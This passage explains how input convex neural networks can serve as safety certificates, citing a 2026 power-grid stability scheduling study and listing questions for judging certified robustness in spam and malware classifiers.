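
Some kinds of safety have no known polyhedron to check against. In *Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained convex networks to predict whether a grid with many solar and wind sources would remain stable after small disturbances. They then used the predictions to schedule power plants on a 118-bus test grid. Without a stability requirement, 27% of the time periods were unstable. Requiring a low score from the network reduced this to zero, and the calculation took about 30 seconds. This result comes from a test on ten days of data and does not prove that the schedules will always be stable.

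Xu and colleagues also show why the safe inputs should be on the convex side. When they trained a network to give stable inputs high scores instead, the accepted region was no longer convex, and the solver found a schedule within an hour in only 70% of cases. In those schedules, 5.6% of the periods were unstable. This was partly because the reversed network predicted stability with only about 90% accuracy.

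### Questions to ask about a proposed use

1. Who causes the error that matters, and in which direction? A one-sided certificate is enough only if nobody gains from the opposite error. Where failures come from equipment and not from an attacker, the relevant question is which mistake does the damage.

2. What does a change cost? Standard tools can add sections to a program automatically, so a limit on added bytes may hardly hinder a malware author. Removing the link from a spam message could defeat its purpose.

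3. Does a norm measure that cost? Weighted ℓ1 works for word counts, but no norm on byte positions gives a sensible cost for an insertion. A practical check is to collect evasions that attackers have already used, measure their size in the proposed norm and compare them with the certified radii. If most are larger, the certificate would not have stopped them.

4. Is the true safe region known? If linear inequalities describe it, the containment test can rule out dangerous errors for every input. If the defender knows it only through labelled examples, as with spam and malware, a radius is the most that convexity can guarantee, and the defender has to measure how often the classifier misses unaltered attacks.
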